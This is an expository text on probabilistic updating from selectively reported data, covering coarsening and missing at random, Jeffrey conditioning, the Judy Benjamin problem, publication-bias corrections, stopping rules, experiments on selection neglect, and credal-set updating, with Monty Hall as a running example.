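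CARgen can't reproduce the helpful host, because a sensor with the reading "door 1 or door 2" needs another reading for door 3, and this host never announces where the car is. The second mechanism, CARgen\*, lets the experimenter discard a reading and start again. Suppose each of the three doors has a sensor that shows whether the car is behind it. The experimenter picks each sensor with probability 1/3, discards any "yes", and passes on any "no". If the car is behind door 1, the first sensor's reading is always discarded, and the other two produce "not door 2" and "not door 3" equally often, just as the host does.

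Discarding is allowed only if the chance of discarding a reading is the same in every world. Suppose the experimenter picks the three sensors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With the car behind door 1, half of all readings are discarded, and "not door 3" makes up half of the rest. With the car behind door 2, only a quarter are discarded, and "not door 3" makes up a third of the rest. The report is no longer equally probable in the two worlds, so CAR fails. Grünwald and Halpern prove that CARgen\*, with this restriction, generates exactly the procedures that satisfy CAR.

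The need to tune the discard rates suggests that such procedures seldom arise by themselves. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, describe them in a way that needs no tuning. Their procedure uses a list of sets of worlds, with repeats allowed, in which every world belongs to exactly k sets. When a world comes up, the procedure reports one of its k sets, chosen with equal probability. The helpful host uses the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} with k = 2. Choosing at random among several such lists, independently of the world, generates all and only the CAR procedures.

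But the lists can become very long. Gill and Grünwald show that the k required can grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). With 21 worlds, one CAR procedure needs k = 10,946, and it is hard to imagine a natural process that works this way.

Jaeger had argued that only the procedures CARgen can produce, which statisticians call *coarsening completely at random*, stay CAR when the source's random choices are slightly disturbed. Gill and Grünwald object that this standard treats a fair coin as fragile, though coins and dice are common and need no tuning. The objection is persuasive for small k, and the helpful host is plausible. But both sides expect CAR to be rare in practice without an independent choice of sensor. A CAR procedure without that choice also needs a well-informed source because, as Gill, van der Laan and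 Robins (1997) point out in *Coarsening at random*, it uses information about the true world that it never reveals to the observer. The host has to know where the car is to avoid it, and then has to keep his choice of goat from revealing what he knows.

### Gaps in data

Statisticians most often encounter the condition in tables with missing entries. Rubin introduced this form in 1976 as *missing at random* (MAR). Whether a value is missing may depend on values the analyst can see but, given those, must not depend on the missing value itself.

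Jaeger illustrates missing at random (MAR) with two medical tests. Every patient takes the first, and only those who test positive take the second. Whether the second result is missing therefore depends only on the first, which is recorded. Among patients who tested negative, the second result is missing whether it would have been positive or negative, so MAR holds. The results are not *missing completely at random*, a stricter condition that requires missingness not to depend on any of the values.

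Grünwald and Halpern adapt an example of a drug trial with dropouts, in which doctors measure patients' blood pressure before and after a course of a new drug. For patients who finish, the report is the exact change. Patients who drop out have no second reading, so their report is compatible with every possible change. Missing at random (MAR) here means that dropouts and finishers have the same distribution of changes. When this holds, the analyst can estimate the drug's effect from the finishers alone.

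Suppose a drug works for 500 of 1,000 patients. If 10% of the patients it helps and 50% of the others drop out, 450 successes and 250 failures remain. An analyst who assumes MAR would then conclude that the drug works for 64% of patients instead of 50%. Grünwald and Halpern cite a real medical study in which physicians judged that a drug's effect on dropouts was very different from its effect on those who stayed.

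MAR is a statement about probabilities, while researchers usually think about causes, such as patients moving house or feeling worse. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, posted in November 2026, translate one into the other. They draw a graph with an arrow for each causal influence and include an extra node for each variable that has gaps, which records whether its value is present. A path in the graph is open if it can carry a statistical association once the other measured variables are held fixed. Under technical assumptions that mainly exclude exact cancellations between effects, MAR holds if and only if the graph has neither of these:

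- an open path between a variable and the node for its own presence;
- an open path between a variable and the node for another variable's presence that keeps operating when the first variable is missing.

The second item explains why dropout can be harmless even when outcomes influence it. Suppose a trial has three visits, and a bad result at the first makes a patient more likely to leave before the second. This creates a path from the first result to whether the second is recorded. If the first result is missing, the patient has already left for good, so the second will be missing whatever the first would have been. The path therefore matters only when the first result is recorded, and MAR still holds. MAR would fail if patients could skip the first visit and return for the second, and their unrecorded condition affected whether they returned.

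The graphs also count against the common advice to use every available extra variable when filling gaps. Mathur and colleagues studied changes in reported sexual identity among members of a Stockholm health cohort, some of whom didn't answer the follow-up survey. Income was on file for almost everyone. In their graph, stigma affects both income and the identity people report later, and parental leave affects both income and whether people respond. Among people with the same income, stigma and parental leave then become associated, which links people's answers to whether they respond. Including income moved the estimates towards "no difference", as the graph predicts. This supports the graph but doesn't prove it, since other causal structures could produce the same shift. Mathur and colleagues expect that careful reasoning of this kind will often leave researchers less confident in MAR.

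### Checking the condition

When the set of worlds is finite, CAR cannot be tested from the reports alone. Gill and colleagues proved that, whatever the frequencies of the reports, some prior combined with some CAR procedure reproduces them exactly, a result they summarize as "CAR is everything". Robins (2015) states the corresponding theorem for data with gaps, provided every case had some chance of being recorded in full. In the blood pressure trial, the data cannot rule out the assumption that the dropouts resemble the finishers.

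Grünwald and Halpern reply that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because their matrix test shows that in many settings no procedure can satisfy the condition. Monty Hall shows how the two results are compatible. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 in many games, the host opens doors 2 and 3 equally often, and a viewer hears only which door the host opened each time. One CAR explanation is that the car is always behind door 1 and the host flips a coin. Another is that the car is never behind door 1, so the host never has a choice. Both fit the record perfectly, but only by giving probability zero to worlds that the contestant considers possible. The matrix test shows that there are no other CAR explanations, and anyone who knows that the car is equally likely to be behind each door can reject these two.

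The untestability result also has limits. Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, considers people who each visit a doctor once. The doctor records the time of the visit and whether a certain disease has already begun. CAR here means that the time of the visit is independent of the time of onset. Divide the study period into two halves. Let p be the share of people who came in the first half and were already ill, and s the share who came in the second half and were still healthy. If visits and onset are independent, p can't exceed P(early visit) × P(early onset), and s can't exceed P(late visit) × P(late onset). P(early visit) × P(late visit) is at most 1/4, and so is P(early onset) × P(late onset), so p × s is at most 1/16. If 40% of people came early and ill and another 40% came late and healthy, p × s would be 0.16, and the data would refute CAR.

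This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gill and colleagues, because the setting is more restrictive. The doctor can only report that onset came before or after the visit, whereas their proof needs every set of worlds to be a possible report. Cator also requires the procedure to meet the condition in every world, including worlds that turn out to have probability zero, which rules out the exemption for such worlds that worked in Monty Hall. Even here, the data can refute CAR but never confirm it, because some procedures that violate CAR produce data that fit it.

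An agent that wants to check therefore has to look beyond the reports. It can first see whether any two possible reports overlap and, if they do, run the matrix test on the worlds it takes seriously. If the test fails, the naive update is wrong for at least one report. If it passes, some suitable procedure exists, but whether the actual source follows one depends on how the source works. The agent can also find out the truth in a sample of cases, for instance by tracking down some of the patients who left the trial. If it can do none of this, it needs a method that doesn't rely on CAR, such as the worst-case approach of van Ommen and colleagues.

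### Reports that give probabilities

So far every report has stated a plain fact. A weather forecast doesn't. Suppose an agent gives heavy rain a probability of 0.1, light rain 0.3 and dry weather 0.6, and then hears a reliable forecast of an 80% chance of rain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this. If the report assigns probabilities α1, …, αn to separate sets U1, …, Un that cover all the worlds, the new probability of A is

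α1 × P(A | U1) + … + αn × P(A | Un).

The agent changes each set's total probability to match the forecast and keeps the proportions within each set. The probability of heavy rain becomes 0.2, light rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.2. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one set's new total is 1.

*Jeffrey conditioning* is also a naive update, and Grünwald and Halpern find when it agrees with the full update. If the forecast is accurate, so that it rains on 80% of the days with that forecast, the two agree exactly when the report is equally probable in all the worlds within each set. The report may still be more probable in one set than in another. Suppose forecasters are twice as likely to announce 80% before heavy rain as before light rain. The odds of heavy to light rain are then 2 × 0.1 to 0.3, or 2 to 3, and heavy rain should get a probability of 0.32 instead of the 0.2 that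 Jeffrey conditioning gives. Grünwald and Halpern consider this condition harder to meet than CAR, though it can be realistic when all the reports assign probabilities to the same sets.

Some reports fit neither rule, for example one that assigns probabilities to two overlapping sets. The most common proposal for these cases is to choose, among all the distributions that agree with the report, the one closest to the prior. *Relative entropy*, also called cross-entropy, measures the distance from the old distribution P to a new one P′ as

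the sum over all worlds w of P′(w) × log(P′(w) / P(w)).

Minimising relative entropy gives the same answer as Jeffrey conditioning wherever Jeffrey conditioning applies, so it also agrees with ordinary conditioning when the agent learns a plain fact. Its main attraction is that it needs no description of the procedure that produced the observation.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen tested this rule in 1981 on a story adapted from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. Half of the area is Blue territory, which belongs to her side, and half is Red. Each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she gives probability 1/4 to being in each of the four. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters Company area, and then the radio dies. Van Fraassen asked how this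 message should affect her probability of being in Blue territory.

Most people say that it should stay at 1/2. Van Fraassen asked many seminar and conference audiences, and this was overwhelmingly their answer. Minimising relative entropy gives something else. Let r be the new probability of Red. The message splits r into 3r/4 and r/4, and the two Blue quarters get (1 − r)/2 each. Minimising the sum over r gives

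r / (1 − r) = e^H / 2, where H = −(3/4) ln(3/4) − (1/4) ln(1/4) ≈ 0.56.

So r is about 0.47, and Blue rises to about 0.53. H measures how even the split within Red is. It is largest for odds of 1 to 1, where r is exactly 1/2. Any other odds make H smaller and push Blue above 1/2. An uneven split moves the Red quarters further from the prior, and the rule reduces the overall departure from the prior by giving Red less weight.

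Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, object that if Judy knew she would receive a message of this kind with uneven odds, she would have to raise her probability of Blue before hearing it. If headquarters sends only messages of this form, her new probability of Blue is never below 1/2 and sometimes above it. Its average therefore can't equal her current 1/2, and no reporting procedure could make the rule's answers correct. Art's reasoning about the guard contained the same error.

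The popular answer also faces an objection, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. If headquarters had said that, given Red, she was certainly in the Headquarters Company area, the message would seem equivalent to "You are not in the Red Second Company area". Conditioning on that removes the area's probability of 1/4 and rescales the rest, which gives Blue a probability of 2/3. Van Fraassen concluded that the popular answer must be wrong, because an update rule should agree with conditioning wherever conditioning applies.

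But whether deleting the quarter is correct depends on the procedure. Suppose headquarters knows where she is and always names one of the two Red areas as the only one she could be in if she is in Red. If she is in Blue, it chooses which area to name at random. She could then hear either message in Blue, which has probability 1/2, so the naive update can't be right for both. She hears the Red Headquarters Company area named with probability 1 if she is there and 1/2 if she is in Blue. The joint probabilities of location and message are 1/4 × 1 and 1/2 × 1/2, which are equal, so Blue stays at 1/2. This is the Monty Hall problem again, with Blue territory as the contestant's door.

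Grove and Halpern extend this treatment to messages with any odds by reading the message as a true statement about what headquarters believes. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities that headquarters might assign to the four quarters. She expects headquarters to report the odds within Red, whatever they are, and trusts it enough to take the average of its possible probabilities as her own. Under these assumptions, the probability headquarters gives Blue is independent of how it divides Red's probability, and conditioning leaves Blue at 1/2 for every message. Grove and Halpern stress that these assumptions are only one plausible way to complete the story. "Uniform" can be defined in several ways, and if headquarters could have sent other kinds of message, Judy might learn something from its choice of this one.

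Minimising relative entropy gives the wrong answer in the Judy Benjamin story because it uses only the content of the message, while the right answer depends on what else headquarters might have said. Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that, under weak conditions, conditioning on messages of this kind can't reproduce the relative entropy answer in any larger space. Grünwald and Halpern extended the result to simpler reports. Suppose a source has two possible reports, each giving probabilities for the same two overlapping sets. Minimising relative entropy can't match the full update for both reports unless the update on each reduces to Jeffrey conditioning, which happens for almost no choice of the probabilities.

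The rule of minimising relative entropy works better when the report gives the mean of many independent observations, such as the average of a thousand rolls of a die. The resulting distribution is then close to the one the full update gives. Grünwald and Halpern note that many of the rule's successful applications are of this kind.

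## Correcting for data that were selectively reported

If CAR fails, an agent that knows the reporting procedure can correct for it. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 3/4 of the time, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Someone tosses the coin ten times and truthfully tells the agent that tosses 2, 5 and 9 were heads.

If the source chose those three tosses in advance and would have reported them however they landed, the probability of three heads is (1/2)^3 = 1/8 with the fair coin and (3/4)^3 = 27/64 with the biased one. The likelihood ratio is 27/8, or 3.375, so the probability of bias rises to 3.375/4.375 = 0.77.

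Suppose instead that the source looked at all ten results and reported three of the heads, chosen at random. (With fewer than three heads, it would have said so.) There are 120 ways to choose three tosses out of ten, and by symmetry the source is equally likely to name any of them. The probability of the report is therefore 1/120 times the probability of getting at least three heads, which is 968/1024, or 0.945, for the fair coin and 0.9996 for the biased one. The likelihood ratio is only 1.057, and the probability of bias rises to 0.51, because the agent has learned only that there were at least three heads, which was very likely with either coin.

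A third source might go through the tosses in order and name the first three heads. Tosses 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 must then have been tails. The biased coin is half as likely as the fair one to produce each tail, so the likelihood ratio is 3.375 × (1/2)^6 = 0.053 and the probability of bias falls to 0.05.

### The general correction

Let θ stand for the hypothesis, here the type of coin. The probability of a report is

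P(report | θ) = P(reported data | θ) × P(source reports them | reported data, θ).

An agent who takes the data at face value uses only the first factor. The agent can correct for the selection by multiplying this factor by the second, the probability that the source would report such data. For the source that picks three heads at random, the factors are as follows.

| | Fair coin | Biased coin | Ratio, biased to fair |
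|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses 2, 5 and 9 are heads | 0.125 | 0.422 | 3.375 |
| Source names them, if they are heads | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Product | 0.0079 | 0.0083 | 1.057 |

The second factor depends on the coin even if the source doesn't know which coin it is. A coin biased toward heads gives the source more heads to choose from, so any particular three are less likely to be reported.

The statisticians Dawid and Dickey worked out this correction in 1977, along with conditions under which an agent can safely take the data at face value. Jaeger lists their article among the works that defined MAR and CAR.

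### Published research

Scientific journals tend to prefer *statistically significant* results, meaning results that would be improbable if the true effect were zero, and researchers often don't submit the others. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) explains that taking selected results at face value is misleading because the largest observations tend to overestimate the true effects.

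Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, describe the process with a selection model:

1. Each study, published or not, has a true effect ω, measured in units of the study's standard error.
2. The study produces an estimate z in the same units, which follows a normal distribution with mean ω and standard deviation 1.
3. The study appears in print with probability p(z).

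The reader sees only the published studies. For a given true effect, the likelihood of a published estimate is

p(z) × φ(z − ω) / E[p(Z) | ω],

where φ is the standard normal curve. The denominator is the overall chance that a study with true effect ω gets published. It is there because the reader never sees the unpublished studies, so the probabilities of the published results alone must add up to 1. *Accounting for sample selection in Bayesian analyses* (2017) derives the same form for experiments in general.

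In their running example, a journal publishes every significant result (z above 1.96 or below −1.96) and a tenth of the rest. If the true effect is 0, a study has a 5% chance of a significant result, so its chance of publication is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. If the true effect is 2, the chance of publication is 0.564. Suppose the journal publishes a study with z = 2. Before correction, this result is e^2, or about 7.4, times more probable if the true effect is 2 than if it is 0. The correction divides each probability by the corresponding chance of publication, which reduces the likelihood ratio to 7.4 × 0.145 / 0.564, or about 1.9.

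The model is useful only if someone can estimate p. Andrews and Kasy do this in two ways. The first uses replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment and reports the outcome whatever it is. If there were no selection and both studies had the same sample size, a significant original with an insignificant replication would be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is ten times as common, significant results are ten times as likely to be published. The second method needs only the original studies but assumes that small and large studies investigate effects of the same typical size. The estimates from small studies should then be distributed like those from large studies, with extra noise added. If fewer insignificant results appear than this predicts, that indicates selection.

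Andrews and Kasy applied the first method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that Colin Camerer and colleagues had repeated. They estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, or 3.8% using the second method. The 95% confidence intervals for 2 of the original studies included zero before correction, compared with 12 afterward.

The 2.9% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, though Andrews and Kasy could firmly reject the hypothesis of no selection. It also combines selection for publication with selection for replication, because Camerer's team chose the most important significant finding in each paper to replicate.

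In Andrews and Kasy's 2017 working paper of the same title, 62 of the original intervals from 73 psychology studies excluded zero, but only 28 of the corrected ones did. In minimum-wage research, the correction reduced the average estimated employment loss from 0.041% to 0.018% for each 1% rise in the wage. Where publication depends mainly on significance, Andrews and Kasy advise readers to accept estimates with z near zero or above 4 and to shrink those with z around 2. They recommend against making journals' thresholds stricter to match, because selection would then move to the new threshold.

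These estimates depend on what drives selection. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) describes a kind of selection that can't be detected from the published statistics. Suppose true effects follow a standard normal distribution, and researchers report each result with a probability equal to their posterior probability that the effect is positive. Multiplying the density of a result by this probability gives the joint density of that result and a positive effect. The published results therefore have the same distribution as unselected reports from a field in which every effect is positive, although a third of them come from negative effects. Knowing the studies' standard errors doesn't always reveal the selection. Unselected replications could, because replications of the negative effects would tend to give negative results.

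### One coin or many

Dawid later argued, in 1994, that selection should not affect a Bayesian's conclusions. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes his argument that a posterior distribution is already conditioned on all the data, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing them. The statistician Stephen Senn illustrated this with drug compounds. Suppose their true effects vary with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has an error variance of 4. A compound with measured effect y then has an expected true effect of y/5. This holds even for the compound with the largest measurement, because the prior already accounts for measurements that are high by chance. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) contrasts this view with the frequentist one, which bases inference on the distribution of the data given that they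 were selected.

Whether Dawid's argument applies to withheld results depends on what they were about. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin twice and publishes only if it gets two heads. If it takes a new coin for each experiment, fair or biased with equal probability, two heads occur in 1/4 of the experiments with fair coins and 9/16 of those with biased ones. A coin with a published result is therefore biased with probability 9/13, or 0.69, the same answer as taking the two heads at face value. But if the laboratory has only one coin and repeats the experiment until it gets two heads, it will eventually publish two heads whichever coin it has, so the probability that the coin is biased stays at 1/2. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* credits Mandel and Rinott with the same distinction for experiments that count successes.

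The same reasoning applies to research findings. Suppose each study has its own true effect and publication depends only on z. A reader who knows how true effects are distributed across all studies, including unpublished ones, can then update on a published z without correcting for selection. Large effects are published more often, which exactly offsets the denominator in the selection model. Andrews and Kasy make the related point that, given the original result, what a replication will find doesn't depend on the publication rule. The reader does need the correction if researchers kept testing the same effect and hid the failures, or if the reader's prior describes only the effects behind published studies. Andrews and Kasy's corrected intervals serve a different purpose, which is to have the stated coverage whatever the true effect is, without relying on a prior.

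### When to stop collecting

Researchers also decide when to stop collecting data. Someone who reports nine heads and three tails might have planned to toss the coin exactly twelve times, or to continue until the third tail. If p is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of the result is 220 × p^9 × (1 − p)^3 under the first plan and 55 × p^9 × (1 − p)^3 under the second. The second constant is smaller because the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves fewer possible orders. Under either plan, the constant cancels when an agent compares values of p, so the likelihood ratio for the biased coin (p = 3/4) against the fair one is 3^9/2^12, or about 4.8. An agent who initially gave the biased coin a probability of 1/2 raises it to about 0.83.

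A *p-value* is the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If we count only results that favour heads, the p-value under the first plan is the probability of nine or more heads in twelve tosses, which is 299/4096 = 0.073. Under the second plan, it is the probability of at least nine heads before the third tail. This means at most two tails in the first eleven tosses, which has probability 67/2048 = 0.033. By the usual 5% standard, only the second result is significant, although the coin landed the same way in both cases. The p-values differ because they include the probabilities of results that didn't occur, and the two plans allow different results.

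According to the *likelihood principle*, the evidence in an experiment depends only on the likelihoods of the actual data, up to a constant factor, so the plan for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant here. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this "stopping rule principle" to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. Leonard Savage, an early Bayesian, heard it from Barnard in 1952 and thought it "patently wrong", but later found it "patently right", as *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) recounts.

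The general correction explains why stopping differs from withholding. If someone decides to stop by looking only at tosses that the agent will also see, the probability of stopping there, given those tosses, is the same for every coin, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. If someone withholds results, the decision depends on data that the agent never sees, and the coin affects those data. Suppose the laboratory with one coin gets one head in each of its first two pairs of tosses, then two heads in the third, and stops. If it publishes all six tosses, the likelihood ratio for four heads and two tails is 81/64 and the probability of bias is 0.56, whether or not the agent knows that the laboratory was waiting for a pair with two heads. If it publishes only the last pair, the agent does need to know this, because taking the pair at face value gives a probability of 0.69, when the correct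 probability is 0.50.

*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule informative if it depends on the unknown quantity in some way other than through the data. For example, an experimenter might secretly weigh a coin beforehand and stop tossing it early if it is biased.

Frequentists object that ignoring the stopping rule also ignores how often a method misleads. An experimenter who computes a p-value after every toss and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually get such a result even with a fair coin. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) agrees that this is cheating when the experimenter reports a p-value. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* raises a similar concern about testing a hypothesis only because the data look striking, since finding some striking discrepancy may be probable even if there is no real effect.

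A Bayesian can reply that likelihood ratios are much harder to abuse. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin until the likelihood ratio favours a particular biased coin over a fair one by at least 20 to 1. Each sequence that ends this way is at least 20 times more probable with the biased coin. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 with the biased coin, so they add up to at most 1/20 with the fair coin. The experimenter therefore succeeds at most 5% of the time, however long they keep tossing.

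This guarantee holds when both hypotheses are exact. If one hypothesis is only that an effect exists, the Bayesian also needs a prior for its size. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated experiments that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations, and found that the posterior odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. But he drew the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, point out that most researchers use default priors, which are chosen for convenience and don't express the researchers' beliefs. For some of these priors, Rouder's check is impossible, and the odds can mislead under optional stopping if the true parameters are fixed instead of drawn from the prior. They conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs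 can fully disregard the stopping rule. This objection weakens the Bayesian position in practice, but it applies to the priors, not to the argument about the twelve tosses.

Stopping rules can also matter to a Bayesian's decisions. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) considers cases where a policy for acting on evidence influences how others collect it. A drug regulator, for example, might have to consider how companies will time their trials once they know what evidence it requires.

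### How people handle selected data

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people make this kind of correction when they know exactly how a source selects. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

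In one task the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was 660/6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their mean estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers gave a mean estimate of 119.4.

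Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the Bayesian answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. The errors reduced participants' expected earnings from the tasks, which were €6.33 with selection and €10.32 without. A further group of 75 participants showed no less neglect after receiving feedback on six earlier tasks.

The group averages hide two main types of participants. Across three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants were best fitted by a value of either 0 or 1. But many were inconsistent, and on average only 3.2 of a participant's eight answers matched their type.

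Most participants seemed able to do the arithmetic, since almost 80% correctly answered a direct question about the average of numbers known to be above, or below, 100. Enke therefore suspected that participants weren't thinking of the hidden numbers, and further treatments support this. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased neglect, although the hidden ones were no harder to infer. When the computer chose at random which numbers to show, participants should have counted each hidden number as 100, but they again averaged only the numbers they saw. So at least part of the apparent failure to understand selection is a more general tendency to overlook missing data.

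Enke repeated the main treatment with 75 new participants and again found median neglect of 0.50. An earlier set of experiments, in which the computer drew 15 numbers, had produced the same pattern, including the effects of the hint and of harder arithmetic. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) independently found strong evidence of selection neglect in a different task, an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments. Neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. One likely reason is that sophisticated investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the outcomes others see make the projects on offer look better than they are.

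## Updating when the procedure is unknown

Every correction so far requires the probability of the report in each world, which the agent often doesn't know. Suppose the contestant has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 3. She knows that he follows the usual rules, but she doesn't know q, the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If she knew q, her chance of winning by staying would be q/(1 + q).

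In the usual game she can switch without worrying about q, because staying never has more than a 1/2 chance of winning. But suppose the car is worth $30,000 to her, a goat is worth nothing, and the host charges $6,000 for switching. Then switching is better only if q is below 2/3. She could put a prior on q, consider every possible value of q, guard against the worst value, or assume that the procedure is ignorable and check how much her choice depends on that assumption.

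### A prior on procedures

The contestant can treat q as another unknown, so that a world consists of a car position and a value of q. Under a uniform prior, all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so if the car is behind door 1, the probability that door 3 opens is the mean of q, which is 1/2. This matches the standard host, so staying wins with probability 1/3. On average, switching is worth $14,000 and staying is worth $10,000.

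For a single game, only the mean of the prior on q matters, so any prior that treats doors 2 and 3 alike gives 1/3. The open door is also evidence about q, because hosts with a high q open door 3 more often. An average of q/(1 + q) should therefore give high values of q more weight than the prior does, and with the correct weights it is 1/3. Averaging over the uniform prior ignores this evidence and gives 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31.

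Over repeated games the contestant can learn q if the host's habit doesn't change. Suppose someone opens all the doors at the end of each game. In ten earlier games she picked door 1 and the car was there, and the host opened door 3 in eight of them. If she started with a uniform prior, her mean for q is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 3/4. If she picks door 1 and the host opens door 3 again, staying wins with probability 3/7, so staying is worth about $12,900 and switching about $11,100.

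Even if nobody ever reveals the car, she can learn q from how often door 3 opens, as long as she knows that the car is equally likely to be behind each door. The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, so a long-run frequency of 60% means that q = 0.8. But if she doesn't know how the car is placed, the same 60% has many explanations:

- The car is behind each door equally often and q = 0.8. When door 3 opens, staying wins 44% of the time.
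- The car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23, and the host flips a fair coin when he has a choice. Staying wins 28% of the time.
- The car is always behind door 1 and q = 0.6. Staying always wins.
- The car is never behind door 1. Staying never wins.

More games would give her a more precise estimate of the 60% but wouldn't help her choose among these, for the same reason that reports alone can't test CAR. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014) observe in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* that we usually can't learn from incomplete data about the process that made them incomplete, although our conclusions may depend critically on that process.

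A prior has the advantage of giving the agent a single probability, which it can use for any decision and revise as evidence comes in. The main objection is that the agent may have nothing to base the prior on. A uniform prior on q treats ignorance of the host's habits as if it were knowledge that they balance out. Shafer places this objection in a long tradition. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert doubted that numerical probabilities could be extended to fields such as medicine, law and business, and in 1956 the statistician R. A. Fisher wrote that "in some cases no probability exists". A Bayesian can answer that the contestant still has to choose a door, and that her choice commits her to some view of the odds.

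De Cooman and Zaffalon (2014), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, point out that modelling why information is missing can be as hard as modelling the subject itself. Medical knowledge carries over from one hospital to another, but the reasons test results go missing may not, so each hospital might need its own model of those reasons.

### Keeping every procedure open

Instead of choosing one probability distribution, the contestant can keep a set of them. Such a set, called a *credal set*, represents beliefs too indefinite for a single distribution. Liell-Cock and Staton introduce the idea in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (2026) with an urn described by Daniel Ellsberg. Of its 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are green or blue in undisclosed proportions. People who may bet on one colour usually choose red. No single distribution makes red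 a better bet than both green and blue, because if green's probability is below 1/3, blue's is above 1/3. In the credal set, red has probability 1/3, while the probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3.

In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon apply this to unknown reporting procedures. For each world, the agent lists the reports the source might give and assumes nothing else about how the source chooses among them. The agent then makes the full update under every procedure that fits the list and could have produced the report, and keeps the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. For the contestant, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability that the car is behind door 1 ranges from 0 to 1/2.

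Under this approach, the agent prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every procedure. With the $6,000 fee, switching is worth $24,000 more than staying if q = 0 and $6,000 less if q = 1, so the contestant has no preference. De Cooman and Zaffalon reach the same conclusion for the usual game, which has no fee, because switching and staying are equally good when q = 1. This rule seems too strict. Without a fee, switching is never worse than staying and is better for every q below 1, which is reason enough to switch.

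The upper limit of 1/2 depends on the contestant being certain that the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2. If he was free to leave all the doors closed, he might open one only when her first choice is right, or only when it is wrong, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that this happens whenever no world forces the source to give the report it gave. The prior then has no effect on the answer, as long as it doesn't exclude any of the worlds compatible with the report.

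Under De Cooman and Zaffalon's *conservative updating rule*, an agent whose data has gaps fills each gap with every possible value, works out the answer each time, and reports the range. The rule assumes that an agent who knew the missing value would learn nothing more about the question from the fact that it was missing. The range can be very wide. De Cooman and Zaffalon try the rule on a standard artificial example from medical diagnosis, in which a smoker has an abnormal chest X-ray. If the other findings are treated as missing at random, the probability of lung cancer is 0.646. Under the conservative rule, it can be anything from 0.10 to 0.94, so the system suspends judgement.

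The lower figure comes from assuming that the patient has tuberculosis, which would account for the X-ray and leave only the 10% risk that every smoker in the example has. Only about 1% of people in the example have tuberculosis, but the rule ignores this because the result might go missing only when it would be positive. De Cooman and Zaffalon answer that the wide range follows logically from not knowing why results are missing. They also say that learning more about the mechanism can shorten the list of possible diagnoses but can never add one that the rule had excluded.

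### Dilation and the value of information

Before the host opens a door, the contestant gives door 1 a probability of exactly 1/3. Afterwards, this becomes the interval from 0 to 1/2, whether the host opens door 2 or door 3. When every possible observation would widen the range of probabilities, the effect is called *dilation*. The statistician Peter Walley gave an example with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2 before anyone sees the first, and anything from 0 to 1 afterwards.

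Art's reasoning about the guard was wrong because either answer would have raised his fear of execution. Dilation doesn't involve this error. If q = 0, the probability of door 1 falls to 0 when door 3 opens and rises to 1/2 when door 2 opens, and if q = 1 these are reversed. For each value of q, the average over the two reports is still 1/3. The interval widens after either report because its lower end comes from a different value of q in each case.

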